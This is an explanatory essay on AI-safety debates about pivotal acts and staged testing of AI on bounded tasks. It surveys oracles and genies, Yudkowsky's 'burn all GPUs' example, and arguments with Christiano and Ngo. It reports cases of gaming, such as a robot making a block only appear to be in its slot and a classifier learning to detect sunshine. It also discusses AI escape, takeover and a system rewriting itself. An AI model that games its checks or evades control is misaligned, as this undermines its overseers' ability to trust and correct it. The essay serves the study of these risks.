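# Pivotal acts and staged testing: trying AI on bounded tasks before high-stakes use

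## Background: limited AI systems and tests in stages

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can learn and do most of the intellectual work people do, rather than one kind of work such as playing chess or filtering email. Experts disagree on exactly what should qualify, as IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* notes. The term does not imply superintelligence, which means ability far above the human level. Alignment is the problem of getting such a system to pursue what its developers or users intend. It is hard partly because modern AI systems learn their behaviour from data and store what they learn as long lists of numbers that even specialists mostly cannot interpret. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler (2019) thought it unwise to assume that future systems would be much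 more transparent.

Developers judge a system largely by what it does. The worry is that a system may become capable of great harm before anyone can confirm what it aims at. In *AGI Ruin*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the most pessimistic writers on the subject, doubts that present techniques will produce a powerful system that people can count on not to kill everyone. This is a low bar for success, and he says he is not asking for perfect goals, formal proof or absolute certainty.

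Two proposals respond to this worry. One is to use an early powerful AI for a pivotal act, an action that would remove or greatly reduce the danger from other, unsafe AIs. The other is staged testing, in which developers try a system on increasingly consequential tasks and move to the next stage only when it passes. Together they suggest a plan in which developers ask the system questions whose answers people already know, have it prove theorems that a program can check, give it a small physical job, and only then trust it with the pivotal act.

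The parts of that plan have separate origins, and no published protocol appears to run the three tests in this order. Question-answering systems are an old theme in writing on AI safety. The proofs come from a thought experiment about a "provability oracle", an AI whose only output is machine-checked proofs, and the physical job comes from Yudkowsky's puzzle about copying a strawberry. Testing in stages is much older than any of these. Carmakers crash test cars and try out the steering on an empty track, and the results hold up fairly well on the road. A pivotal act would be more like a single drive that nobody can repeat, and it is far from obvious how much anyone could infer about it from earlier tests.

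### Oracles, genies and sovereigns

Much of the vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who sorted powerful AI systems into types in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, defines an oracle as a system that only answers questions. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for another. A sovereign acts in the world on its own authority to pursue objectives that may be very long-range. Some ordinary machines are limited versions of these types. A pocket calculator is a narrow oracle for arithmetic, and a participant in the reading group suggested industrial robots as genies and automated trading systems as sovereigns.

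The types can be ranked only roughly from safe to dangerous, because the boundaries between them are blurry. Operators can seal off an oracle and let out only its answers, while a genie needs some access to the world. Operators who intend to confine a genie tightly anyway might do better to ask an oracle for a blueprint and inspect it before building anything. But someone could also ask an oracle how to do a genie's task and follow the instructions step by step. A genie good enough at working out what its users mean is hard to tell from a sovereign that serves the same users. Bostrom concluded that the types differ only in which precautions suit them, since all of them could ultimately bring about the same things.

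In an old reply that the reading-group guide reprints, Yudkowsky rejected the common hope that an oracle, a machine that only answers questions, needs no goals and so cannot have bad ones. He argued that to answer a hard question, a system has to decide what to find out, how to think about it, and which of an enormous number of possible outputs to give. People overlook this work because their own answers come without a feeling of effort or purpose. If he is right, even the first and mildest kind of test involves a system that plans.

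### Task AGI

Yudkowsky calls the genie a task AGI, meaning a generally capable AI built to carry out limited orders from its users. His running example is an order to paint every car on Earth pink, which a safe task AGI would carry out as intended. *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* (Yudkowsky, 2016), a page on the wiki Arbital, describes ways a literal-minded machine could get this wrong. It might paint everything pink to be sure of covering anything that could count as a car. It might use white paint under pink light because white paint is cheaper, or build self-replicating machines that keep going after the last car is done.

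He gave four reasons to expect such a system to be easier to make safe than a sovereign. It can ask its users questions before and during a task. Its tasks come to an end and require only limited effort within a limited region. Its designers can limit its power to what the task needs, whereas a sovereign would presumably improve itself as far as it could. Its goal is also simpler to describe, since explaining what counts as curing cancer without harming the patients is difficult, but less difficult than explaining everything people value.

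These advantages have limits. A system can ask about an ambiguity only if it has recognised it. According to the reading-group guide, a preview of the outcome would also have to fit a great deal into a short conversation, so it would help only where the system could tell that some feature might bother the user but not whether it would. A system that was wrong about its users' values, with no sign of where, would have nothing useful to raise. Constant consultation is also slow, and a heavily supervised AI may lose out to rivals that run without such supervision.

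Getting an AI system to finish a task and stop is difficult. One obvious design is a "satisficer", a system that accepts any plan whose expected result is good enough instead of searching for the best one. Yudkowsky argues that this rule doesn't exclude a plan such as "rewrite yourself as a system that optimises without limit", because that plan also gives a good enough result. Bostrom considered the option of ordering a genie to stop a largely illusory safeguard, since the genie would disregard the order if completing its current command had become a final goal.

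The sharpest disagreement is about power. Arbital's *Limited AGI* proposes avoiding dangerous searches altogether, rather than running them and trying to make sure the answers are harmless. This is difficult for two reasons. First, more resources and intelligence help with almost any goal, so designers would have to suppress, in many places at once, the system's tendency to seek them. Second, a general system does not have separate modules for thinking about cars and planes, so designers cannot set its ability high for cars and low for planes.

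Drexler expected nearly the reverse. He argued that if developers penalise a system for the computing it uses and for its side effects, optimisation will remove whatever the task does not require, much as the design of a racing car leaves no room for a busload of passengers. In his example, an efficient translation program will never plan a route for a vehicle. The example is less convincing now, because today's leading language models use the same network to translate, write software and work on mathematics. But his argument was about systems that developers optimise to do one task with little computing and few side effects, and the industry has mostly built something else. The argument may still accurately describe what developers could do. The Arbital view of general skills is the safer assumption for testing existing systems.

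Yudkowsky also named a drawback of task AGI, which he called moral hazard. A task AGI takes orders for as long as it runs, and its users may be tempted to use each one to gain power for themselves. The makers of a sovereign face that temptation mainly while they are building it. Bostrom saw the same risk in an oracle that works exactly as its designers intended. None of the tests in the three-step plan addresses this risk, because they evaluate only the machine, not the people giving it orders.

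Limiting an AI also makes it less useful. *Relevant limited AI* describes the search for a task that a limited system could do and that would significantly reduce the larger danger. An AI confined to proving theorems would not stop anyone from building an unconfined one, and humanity lacks the coordination to stick to one kind of AI indefinitely. Discussions of limited AI therefore often turn to pivotal acts, which are supposed to make a system worth having even with the limits that make it safer.

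### What makes a task bounded

A bounded task is limited in space, time, effort and effects, and the system can finish it and stop. Five properties of a task matter for testing, and writers have mostly discussed them separately.

The extent of a task's effects is how far they reach in space and time. A task can have a clear end point and still have extensive effects. Painting all the cars pink, for example, would be finished once every car was pink, but it would affect every country on Earth. Simply instructing a system to keep its effects small can cause other problems, because a system that minimised change might freeze everything within reach, or tamper with people's brains so that nobody noticed the pink cars.

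Reversibility is whether people can undo the result, or halt the work partway and be no worse off. Arbital describes an "abortable" plan as one that the system can convert into a low-impact plan at any moment and fairly quickly. Switching off the AI is not enough for this, because if it was halfway through building tiny machines, those have to switch off too.

People's ability to check a result varies surprisingly, even for very simple tasks. In the comments under the same page, one participant passed on a story from the roboticist Chelsea Finn. Her group had demonstrated a task to a robot (putting a block into a slot, as the participant remembered it), trained the robot to recognise success, and then trained it to produce results it would recognise as success. The robot placed the block so that it appeared on camera to be in the slot but was some way off. Adding data on the position of the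 robot's joints apparently solved the problem. The story is second-hand and the fix was easy, but the check had failed on a task whose result a person could very easily have judged.

How much a system can communicate matters because its messages can influence whoever reads them. An oracle restricted to yes or no answers sends one bit per question, while one that writes free text has room to persuade or mislead, and that room grows with each question. Finally, the difficulty of the task determines the minimum capability a system needs to pass.

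| Task | Extent of effects | Reversibility | Checking the result | What the system can communicate | Ability needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question with a known answer | Whatever readers do with the answer | High, if nobody acts on it | Easy: compare with the known answer | From one bit to pages of free text | Low to high, depending on the question |
| Proof of a theorem chosen in advance | Very small | High: a program can discard the proof | Mechanical | As little as one bit, if people see only the verdict | From routine to beyond any living mathematician |
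| Small physical task | Meant to stay on a bench or in a room | Partial: anything that escapes may be beyond recall | Moderate for the product, hard for side effects | Little in words, but the object itself can carry information or do harm | From moving a block to engineering far past the present state of the art |
| Pivotal act | Worldwide and lasting | Little or none | Mostly after the fact | Potentially a great deal: plans, designs, advice | Very high |

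The entries describe tasks as their designers intend them. A capable system might act outside the task, for example by breaking out of its computer, and then the first two columns would no longer apply.

A task can have little effect on the world and still require a very capable AI system. A proof of a famous open conjecture might change nothing except a file on a disk, yet be beyond every living mathematician. Copying a strawberry down to its cells would produce only another strawberry, but a machine that could do it would have a degree of control over matter that nobody has today, and that same control could make weapons. Testers who set such tasks limit the task's effects, but they still have a very powerful system in the laboratory during the test. An easy task avoids this, but systems can pass it while being too weak for the results to reveal much about the stronger systems that will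 follow.

### What a test can measure

A passed test may be evidence of three things, and people often mistake evidence of one for evidence of another. One is capability, whether the system can do the job. Even for capability, test results generalize less well for AI systems than for people. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* points out that IQ scores often predict academic and career success for people in high-income countries, while the abilities of AI systems are not correlated in the same way. A system that proves hard theorems may be poor at handling a glass of water.

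A test may also measure whether a system is willing to follow instructions, meaning that it does what its users asked, within the limits they set, when it could do otherwise. Finn's robot had the skill to move a block, but its training rewarded the appearance of success, so that is what it produced. Other cases of passing for the wrong reason can be harder to spot. Arbital gives the example of a program trained to pick out camouflaged tanks from photographs, where every picture of a tank was taken on a sunny day and every picture of an empty forest on a cloudy one. A program that had learned to detect sunshine would get full marks on any test made from the same set of photographs.

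The most important question about a system meant for a pivotal act is how it behaves when it has real power and its mistakes would be serious and irreversible. A bounded task cannot test this directly, because its designers have deliberately removed the serious consequences of failure. They have to infer it from behaviour in safer conditions. Drexler was fairly confident about such inferences. He argued that similar but simpler systems will come before advanced ones, and that large failures rarely happen without smaller ones first, which developers will be watching for.

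The two commenters under the Arbital page disagreed about much the same point. One thought the difficulty of these problems was an empirical question, and that better learning methods would solve most of them. The other worried that experiments might not settle the question before the mission-critical stage. A small model might seem to have learned a concept perfectly, the second commenter wrote, only because the test problems were the same as the training problems, which would leave the critical assumption untested. Drexler's generalisation is reasonable for engineering as a whole, where there are many projects and a rare surprise is tolerable, but it is much less reassuring about an act that people would attempt only once.

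## What counts as a pivotal act

Yudkowsky defined pivotal acts as actions that will make "a large positive difference a billion years later". He wrote the definition for Arbital, and the page is now on LessWrong, the forum where much of the argument about it has taken place. The billion-year timescale distinguishes events that decide whether humanity has a future from events that matter mainly to the people living through them. Yudkowsky calls the bad counterpart of a pivotal act an existential catastrophe. For example, he does not count a mass malfunction in which robotic cars deliberately run over pedestrians as an existential catastrophe, because the survivors would bury the dead and carry on.

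The page also defines pivotal acts more practically, as good events that "upset the current gameboard" and either secure a win or drastically raise the chance of one. Winning here means getting through the arrival of superintelligence with most of what people could value about the future still possible.

"Pivotal" used to cover losses as well. An older version of the page listed both the uploading of human minds and a misaligned AI taking over the universe, because either would permanently change the situation. This definition became awkward as more people started using the word. Raemon's *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* (2022), a LessWrong post complaining about loose usage, dates the term to 2015. Raemon recalls hearing people discuss it only from 2020, with a surge when MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) released a series of conversations in 2021. In November 2021,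 a commenter pointed out that the answer to "how hard is the easiest pivotal act?" depends heavily on whether destroying the world counts, because destroying it looks much easier than saving it. Yudkowsky agreed, and on 16 November the commenter edited the page so that pivotal acts were good by definition. The term covering both good and bad events became "astronomically significant events", which few people use.

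The definition doesn't require a takeover, a single actor, or even an AI, but some confusion has remained since the edit. *Pivotal act*, a page of notes on Issa Rice's wiki, tentatively defines the term as something that lets a single entity take over the world, or stops others from doing so, and raises the question of whether destroying the world counts. Johannes Mayer complained in *Pivotal Acts might Not be what You Think they are* (2023) that many people hear the phrase as a dystopian plan to deploy an AGI and seize control. The misreading is understandable, because many proposed acts would need a great deal of force.

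### Why the term is guarded

Yudkowsky calls "pivotal act" a guarded term, meaning one that people should keep narrow because they will be tempted to stretch it. The temptation comes when someone shows that a project matters less than its backers had hoped. They can nearly always reply that it is still relevant through some longer chain of causes.

His example is a funder who worries about AI wiping out humanity and offers grants for "AI safety". An applicant would find it much easier to write about unemployed truck drivers, or about who is liable when a factory machine crushes a worker, than about how to make an AI safe when it is smarter than its makers. The applicant might then argue that unemployment slows the world economy, that slow growth makes countries more hostile, and that hostile countries are more likely to race to build AI. Each link is possible, but the same reasoning would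 make almost any respectable research project count as work on human survival, and the funder would end up paying for papers academics would have written anyway.

To block such arguments, the page excludes any act that is just one of many inputs to a large pool of good things, such as world economic growth or goodwill between nations. Truckers' jobs are one influence among thousands on growth, and growth is one of many influences on whether countries race. Mathematical progress is another such pool, which is the main reason the provability oracle does not qualify. An act qualifies if it produces something that would otherwise not exist and that could change the outcome more or less by itself.

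The older version of the page listed more examples. Curing cancer, proving the Riemann hypothesis (a famous unsolved problem about prime numbers) and making a billion dollars on the stock market were not pivotal. Raising human intelligence counted if the best enhanced people became qualitatively smarter than any unenhanced person alive, but an extremely expensive treatment that raised IQ by about five points did not. Yudkowsky considered two cases borderline: a gene therapy that brought everyone up to an IQ of at least 120, and a unified world government with strong powers to monitor dangerous technologies.

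These are judgements, and according to the page, nobody would need them if people could put solid numbers on how much each act improves the odds. The pool test is still useful for spotting weak arguments, but it helps less in close cases because someone who wants an act to pass can describe the pool more narrowly. For example, a contribution that is a tiny share of all mathematics may be a large share of the mathematics of one alignment problem.

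Some readers disliked being told how to use the term. One commenter on Raemon's post stopped reading the Arbital page partway through, and wrote that it gave the impression of a whole field with settled usage when it was probably describing half a dozen people talking in MIRI's office. Others objected to the label itself, since "pivotal" and "act" are ordinary words that people believe they already understand. One proposed "gigayear benefit", which newcomers would at least look up.

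### The deck of cards

The page compares the development of AI to dealing from a deck of cards. Red aces are good superintelligences, black aces are fatal ones, and the many other cards are lesser systems such as chess programs and voice assistants. Dealing continues until an ace turns up or some other card stops the game.

In a card game that ends when the first ace is dealt, the other cards don't affect how it ends. In a well-shuffled deck, the chance that the first ace is red equals the share of aces that are red. If three aces in ten are red, the chance is 30%. Adding or removing other cards doesn't change it, and neither does dealing 1% faster or slower. Yudkowsky uses this analogy to answer people who say that companies will build voice assistants instead of general AI because customers want the assistants. Voice assistants may well come first, but they are like ordinary cards, and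 the game continues after them.

A pivotal card is one that changes the aces. The page's example raises the share of red aces from 10% to 90%. A card that raised the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% would be highly desirable but wouldn't count, because it wouldn't change the nature of the game. A joker that permanently prevented anyone from drawing an ace would be astronomically significant but not necessarily good, since it would rule out the red aces too.

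The card comparison doesn't specify a threshold for a pivotal act between one percentage point and eighty. It also assumes that ordinary cards do not affect the aces, which is much less obvious for AI than for playing cards. Voice assistants bring in money that funds more powerful systems, and developers and governments learn from their failures and might use those lessons later. If ordinary events can each shift the share of red aces by one point, eighty of them would have the same effect as the single pivotal card.

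### Fifty researchers at 10,000 times normal speed

The most detailed positive example on the page would not save the world by itself. In it, a genie can design and build molecular nanotechnology, machines that work at the scale of molecules, but its makers have restricted it from modelling human minds in any great detail. They order it to build a device that scans human brains and runs them at high speed with as little error as possible. The genie has to work out how to do this without simulating whole brains as test cases, so it cannot test the whole process beforehand. The operators then use the device to upload fifty researchers, which means copying their minds into software, and run them at 10,000 times normal speed.

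At that speed, each researcher would get 10,000 days of experience, or about 27 years, per calendar day. Together, the fifty would do nearly 1,400 years of work each day. If the closest rival project were six months behind, each researcher would have about 5,000 years before it caught up.

The researchers would still have to solve the alignment problem, and they might fail. Yudkowsky counts the upload as pivotal because it would let the fifty of them do decades or centuries of unhurried, cumulative research, instead of racing everyone else at equal speed with little time to check their work. It also passes the pool test, because these would be the only uploads in the world rather than a small addition to many.

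The advantage would apply mainly to thinking. Anything the researchers needed from the outside world would seem to take 10,000 times longer, so a one-day laboratory experiment or training run would feel like a 27-year wait. That would matter little if alignment were mostly a problem of mathematics and careful argument. If it needed repeated experiments on large systems, the researchers would spend most of their time waiting, unless those experiments ran much faster too. The example also assumes that fifty people could stay sane and keep working together for centuries.

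### "Burn all GPUs"

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky writes that developers would have to align an AI well enough for it to do "some single very large thing" that stops anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. His usual and best-known example of such a pivotal act is "burn all GPUs", though he says he does not advocate it. GPUs (graphics processing units) are the chips on which developers train and run most large AI systems.

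He thinks burning all GPUs would be a poor choice in practice. Tiny machines would have to hunt down every GPU in an enormously complicated open environment, which he considers needlessly difficult to align. But he says every pivotal use of an AI he knows of lies outside the Overton window, the range of ideas people can propose in public without being dismissed, so he picked an example he could honestly disown. He calls burning all GPUs a "mild overestimate" of the power needed to keep someone else from destroying the world in the next six months or three years. If it were not an overestimate, he adds, it would be the least demanding act that works, and he would have to defend it as the right answer.

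A pivotal act is best read as a measure of how powerful an AI system is. Yudkowsky tests proposals for making AI safe by asking how each would align a system that could shut down every GPU in the world. He claims that many proposals fail immediately, because either the system could not do anything that powerful or the proposal gives no way to align one that could. If he is right about the power required, a system that can pass only easy tests is far less powerful than a pivotal act requires.

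His denial covers only the particular example. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Andrew Critch, who prefers change made through many actors, writes that the same passage seems to advocate using AI for some forceful pivotal act. That reading is fair, since *AGI Ruin* argues that whoever gets AGI first "must execute" such an act while few others have it.

It is less clear that burning all GPUs would meet the Arbital definition, because people could build new chips within a few years, and the burning might make no difference a billion years later. A commenter made a similar point about bombing every chip factory on Earth, which seemed only borderline under the revised wording. Burning the GPUs would count only if the machines kept destroying new chips for as long as necessary, or if people used the delay to solve the underlying problem. Another commenter thought that all the acts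 Yudkowsky had proposed could be kept up in this way, allowing a delay of any length. If so, "burn all GPUs" is shorthand for a continuing operation, which would require much more trust in the machine than a single round of destruction.

### Hard cases

An international halt to AI development, achieved through diplomacy without AI's help, could count as pivotal. The definition does not specify who or what performs the act, although *AGI Ruin* discusses the narrower idea of a "pivotal use" of an AGI. Whether a halt qualifies depends on how complete it is. Yudkowsky argues there that if all the powerful actors held back together, this would only postpone the deadline, because weaker actors would eventually be able to build AGI with a smaller share of the world's computing power. In his view, the deadline would go away only if progress in both hardware and software stopped everywhere. So a voluntary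 pause by the largest companies would not meet the definition, but an enforced worldwide stop probably would. The world government on his old borderline list was a similar case. A permanent ban would be decisive but not clearly good.

Delaying AGI by one year does not count as a pivotal act unless there is a plan for using the year. Raemon's main complaint was that people were using "pivotal act" for anything that delayed AGI by a few years or decades. A commenter replied that a delay can qualify if it comes with a way to use the time to reach a good outcome. If a second plan would succeed provided humanity survived for six years after AGI, then six years is enough. Another commenter's usual example was to delay AGI by ten years and spend them on alignment. The theory was that alignment will be much easier once people can see what AGI looks like, but not so easy that the leading company could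 solve it during a lead of about six months. On this view, a single year could be pivotal if a solution were nearly finished, though it is hard to see how anyone would know that at the time.

A large defensive software-patching campaign is harder to judge. Suppose an AI system found and repaired most security flaws in the world's important software. This would block at least one of the routes to disaster that Yudkowsky lists, in which an AI breaks into other computers and uses them to build something smarter than itself. It would not stop an AI from persuading or bribing a person to help it, or stop anyone from building a dangerous AI. Good security also depends on many things besides patching. By his account of the danger, the campaign is worthwhile but not pivotal. Someone who thought nearly all the risk came from AI hacking computers could reasonably call it pivotal under the same definition.

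The last case is an act that stops most rivals but not all. Yudkowsky has remarked that if someone managed to stop one particular company, an open-source group might destroy the world a year later. Whether such an act counts as pivotal depends partly on how dangerous each rival is. Suppose, for illustration, that there are six rivals, and each has an independent 50% chance of building a fatal AI. The chance that none of them does is about 1.6%. Stopping five of them raises it to 50%, which is surely a drastic improvement. But if each rival were 99% likely to build a fatal AI, stopping five would still leave only a 1% chance of avoiding one. The rivals' chances may also not be independent. If they all used similar methods with the same hidden flaw, the one that remained would be nearly as dangerous as all six. And new rivals would go on appearing as computing became cheaper.

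In all four cases, whether the act counts as pivotal depends on a forecast as well as on the definition. One participant in a later discussion observed that people may not be able to know in advance whether an act would be pivotal. A developer can therefore intend to use an AI for a pivotal act and give reasons for expecting it to work, but whether the act was pivotal will be clear only much later.

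### Better odds or more time

People use "pivotal act" to mean either an act that greatly raises the odds of success or one that removes the time pressure from competing AI projects. The two senses usually go together. The difference came up in the discussion of a post by Thomas Cederborg, which LessWrong's *Pivotal Acts* index dates to October 2024.

Cederborg imagined a limited AI that shuts down every competing project, uploads a team of designers and keeps them calm and rational while they work out what a more powerful successor should aim at. He argued that even this might not buy much time, because what he calls internal time pressure would remain after the outside competitors were gone. He said in his original title that a pivotal act AI might not buy a lot of time, and the commenter johnswentworth objected that an act that doesn't buy ample time isn't pivotal. Martin Randall replied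 with the example of the fifty uploaded researchers, arguing that uploading them counts as pivotal because it changes the odds, whether or not it guarantees ample time. Johnswentworth marked his agreement with the reply.

Cederborg then pointed out that many people, apparently including Yudkowsky at times, use "pivotal act" as shorthand for shutting down all other AI projects. He changed the title anyway, because calling the launch pivotal implied that it was good, which he had not meant to say. An AI that removed all competitors would make extinction less likely, but might also make it easier for someone to build a powerful successor that had a terrible goal and worked exactly as intended. He thought some of those outcomes would be much worse than extinction. So an act can relieve the pressure from rivals without being pivotal.

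His second scenario shows the reverse. Dave launches an AI that permanently stops all unauthorised projects and guarantees that any successor will pursue exactly the goal its designers choose. Almost everyone would otherwise have died, so the launch easily meets the definition. But the designers have to launch a sovereign very soon afterwards, and one of the goals they are considering has a flaw that nobody has noticed. It involves adding up everyone's preferences after rescaling them to have the same variance, so that stronger preferences don't count for more merely because they are stronger. An AI with this goal would reduce suffering and give people long, pleasant lives, but it would also very gently reduce the population until humanity died out over a few dozen generations, without anyone minding. Avoiding this outcome depends on someone spotting the flaw in time.

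The Arbital wording supports the first sense, better odds. The second sense, buying time, persists because most proposed acts, including uploading researchers, are supposed to improve the odds that way. The choice between the two senses also affects what the AI would have to do. Scanning some brains is very difficult, but the AI can stop once it has finished. To hold back every rival indefinitely, it would have to keep watching the whole world and intervening in it, and it would begin to resemble a sovereign.

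### Whether people should use the term

A commenter on Raemon's post suggested dropping the term "pivotal act", arguing that it artificially divides a continuous range of actions and encourages people to think up heroic ones, when people mostly don't make complex systems safe through heroic changes. They used the writer David Chapman's phrase "wrong-way reduction", which means replacing a messy problem with a tidy one that turns out to be harder. In this case, the messy problem is reducing the risk from AI, and the tidy but probably harder one is designing nanobots to destroy GPUs. The commenter also challenged readers to name any pivotal acts from the past three billion years.

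The person replying in the same thread argued that AGI destroys the world by default, and that no smooth process leads from 2022 to a good future unless people deliberately take some major action. (A later commenter attributes this case for doom to Rob Bensinger of MIRI.) They wrote that a general rule that heroism seldom works doesn't help people recognize the exceptions, and "you just die if you over-rely on the heuristic". They also argued that the lack of past examples proved little, because AGI would be something new. In response to the charge of false tidiness, they said concrete plans look harder than vague ones only because people can see what is wrong with them.

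The objector answered that this misrepresented the claim, which was about where most safety comes from. Engineers make a nuclear power plant safe by intervening at many points and adding layers of defence so that one failure does not spread. A team of firefighters might still save the plant in an emergency. Armed police could have prevented the Chernobyl disaster by storming the control room and shutting down the reactor, but nobody would design a safety programme around that. The objector preferred to look for "steering forces", such as market incentives, culture and useful theory, that could pull development in a better direction without any single event looking important at the time. For example, developers may increasingly want aligned systems because such systems perform better, although the objector did not claim this would be enough.

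Jan Kulveit sets out a similar view at more length in *continuity assumptions*. He traces much of the disagreement about AI safety to whether people expect true jumps or only steep but continuous change. Those who expect jumps divide systems into weak and strong, and actions into weak and pivotal, and end up reasoning about few continuous quantities. He doubts that argument will settle this soon, because he thinks such intuitions come from a lifetime of doing mathematics and science and change little in response to any single piece of evidence. He also stresses that continuity does not make the world safe.

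Raemon was sympathetic to parts of the objection but thought that people who disliked the idea should avoid the term rather than water it down. Raemon wrote that humanity has to get out of the period of acute danger somehow, and that many plans that sound helpful do not achieve this even in combination. The objector agreed that it was worth asking what safe end point a plan implies. Both sides can ask this question without drawing a sharp line between pivotal and ordinary acts, and it applies as well to a programme of regulation as to a fleet of nanobots.

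The power plant comparison is persuasive for dangers that build up slowly enough for people to add layers of protection, but much less so if one failure could kill everyone before they learn from it. People's views of the term therefore depend heavily on how likely they think disaster is. Someone who gives humanity a 1% chance of surviving advanced AI will look for an act that could change that number completely. For someone who puts the chance at 90%, no act can add more than ten percentage points, so almost nothing will seem pivotal.

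## Whether one decisive act is needed

Yudkowsky's case for a pivotal act takes up points 4 to 9 of *AGI Ruin*, which MIRI publishes on its own site. He argues that developers cannot get humanity safely past the arrival of AGI by building only weak systems. The argument has five steps:

1. Soon after one developer can build an AI that could destroy the world, several others will be able to do the same.
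2. A developer who builds only a weak, safe system does nothing to stop them.
3. Stopping them takes a great deal of power.
4. An AI with that much power is not passively safe. (A passively safe system is harmless because it is too weak to do serious damage, whatever it aims at.)
5. There is therefore no "pivotal weak use", meaning a task that a passively safe AI could do and that would keep every other AI from destroying the world.

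If he is right, developers will eventually have to run a system in conditions where it could kill everyone, and rely on it not to, no matter how many tests on bounded tasks it has passed. His main critics share much of his worry. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, begins *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) by accepting that powerful AI systems have a good chance of deliberately and permanently taking control from humanity, but he rejects the idea that preventing this depends on one act.

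### How soon others would catch up

Yudkowsky expects that two years after the leading developer can destroy the world, five others will be able to. GPUs are everywhere, and researchers keep improving their algorithms and publishing the improvements, so weaker and weaker groups can build AI that dangerous. He gave Richard Ngo, who worked on AI governance, a similar estimate in a September 2021 conversation whose transcript they published: in the best case, there will be a period of three months to two years in which only a very few groups have AGI.

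In a group chat the same month, Yudkowsky described how the technology might spread. In his scenario, DeepMind builds it first, and another company follows within about a year unless a foreign government steals the code at once. If that company is a cautious one such as Anthropic, it may also hold back. A couple of years later the technology reaches Facebook's AI laboratory, home hobbyists, and intelligence agencies copying it from one another. China and Russia might sensibly decide not to run their stolen copies while France hands its copy to three French companies. Anyone with a copy can make the AI more capable by giving it more computing power, which he compares to turning up a dial. He expects the fourth group to do this even if the first three do not.

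He didn't derive these dates from anything, and the story works about as well with five years as with two, but it depends on the number of groups continuing to grow. Ngo and Yudkowsky argued about this assumption in a later conversation, by comparison with nuclear weapons. Ngo imagined Yudkowsky in the 1930s predicting that thirty years after the first atomic bomb, people would be able to build one in their back yards, and that governments would be too incompetent to prevent it. Ngo doubted that he himself could have found a good answer at the time, but the prediction didn't come true.

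Yudkowsky agreed that nuclear weapons had gone surprisingly well, but he attributed this to features that AGI lacks. Not every country can mine uranium, enrichment centrifuges stayed hard to build, and nobody gains from starting a nuclear war. He compared AGI instead to a bomb that produces "streams of gold" for its owners until, at some unmarked setting, it ignites the atmosphere. AGI's owners would get richer each time they turned it up, without knowing which increase would be fatal.

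Carl Shulman, who also took part, compared arms treaties. The nuclear and chemical agreements included inspections and worked, but the biological weapons treaty had none because the major powers didn't care much about those weapons. He said the AI equivalent of the biological weapons treaty would be for everyone to sign a nice-sounding, unenforced statement of safety principles and keep building. Yudkowsky found this very plausible.

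Ngo and Yudkowsky came closest to agreement on computer chips. Ngo cited an OpenAI estimate that better algorithms had made AI training 44 times more efficient over seven years. At that rate, a job that needs 1,000 chips today would need about 23 in seven years. Yudkowsky accepted that if governments controlled all the training chips, the great powers could keep an AGI locked up for those seven years despite the improvement, but only if the AGI, like a nuclear weapon, had clearly marked danger points and nobody was tempted to turn it up. He also worried that a new approach to AI might eventually force governments to control individual GPUs. The time limit in his argument therefore depends on politics as well as technology, and governments might be able to extend it. He thinks they won't, but Ngo's example from the 1930s shows how badly forecasts about governments can go wrong.

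### Whether a weak system could be enough

When people ask why developers can't just use AI for some harmless-sounding job, Yudkowsky usually answers either that the job requires dangerous abilities after all, or that doing it would not stop other AI projects. As an example of the second problem, he writes that a sponge is very passively safe, but building one does not stop Facebook from destroying the world six months later. For these reasons, finding a limited AI that would still make a real difference remains an open problem.

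Yudkowsky also gives a general reason to think the search will fail. People can't stop all the rival projects now, because the rivals don't want to be stopped and are about as capable as the people trying to stop them. He argues that an AI that could stop them would therefore have to do something its makers could not work out for themselves and were not close to working out. He concludes that such an AI can't be safe merely by being weak. It would be like the core of a nuclear reactor, which stays safe only while its operators actively maintain the properties that keep it from melting down.

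Developers could not limit an AI capable of a pivotal act to that one helpful task, because general skills carry over to other tasks. In Yudkowsky's comparison, a system that learns to drive red cars can also drive blue ones. Similarly, an AI that can design tiny machines to destroy computer chips has most of the skills it needs to design tiny machines that kill people.

This argument overlooks that people may be unable to do something today because they lack workers or evidence, and not only because nobody is clever enough. Human programmers can't check all the world's important software for flaws, mainly because there is so much of it, but a very large number of competent AI systems might manage it. Governments that won't restrict AI today might do so after seeing what a later system can do, even if that system plays no part in persuading them. In both cases, later AI could make something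 possible without any system being far cleverer than its makers. Yudkowsky could reply that neither would stop every rival, and that a million competent AI systems acting together are not obviously weak.

Ngo questioned whether great ability has to be dangerous. Evolution shaped human brains to compete for power, and hardly at all to do science. He inferred that it should be much easier to build an AI as good as Einstein at science than one equally good at taking over the world. For example, developers might train an AI on experiments lasting a few hours or days. It could become excellent at finding patterns in the results but still lose track of its task during a month-long run, because its training had never rewarded long memory.

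Yudkowsky thought that limiting an AI's attention span, and raising the limit only as far as the task required, was a sensible but insufficient precaution. He recalled a language model that was trained on passages of about 380 tokens (short pieces of text) but could handle about 4,000. Ngo wasn't surprised by a tenfold increase, and Yudkowsky said that after seeing one he wouldn't be surprised by a hundredfold increase. He also pointed out that human brains evolved through selection for tasks like chipping flint axes and outwitting each other, yet could also build nuclear power stations.

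He admitted that his view of intelligence doesn't rule out a narrow but brilliant system. He said that if a pivotal act required only machine-checkable proofs, he would immediately switch to working on it. But he thought a real one would need an AI noticeably better than people at molecular-scale engineering. Nate Soares of MIRI, who moderated the conversations, concluded that they had two big disagreements. One was whether AI systems will quickly acquire a deep kind of general ability that makes them dangerous. The other was how easily politics, or AI systems that are not frightening, could end the period of danger. Ngo could be right about one and wrong about the other. For example, an AI that was brilliant at science and had no interest in power would be a great relief, but its owners would still need a way to deal with everyone else's AI.

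### Many contributions instead of one

Christiano expects AI systems to get better at research gradually, including research on AI. He thinks Yudkowsky is wrong to picture one AI suddenly becoming able to build nanotechnology and overpower humanity while the rest of the world looks much as it does now. By the time an AI could defeat humanity with nanotechnology, he expects slightly weaker ones to have already transformed science and engineering, or to have killed people in some more ordinary way.

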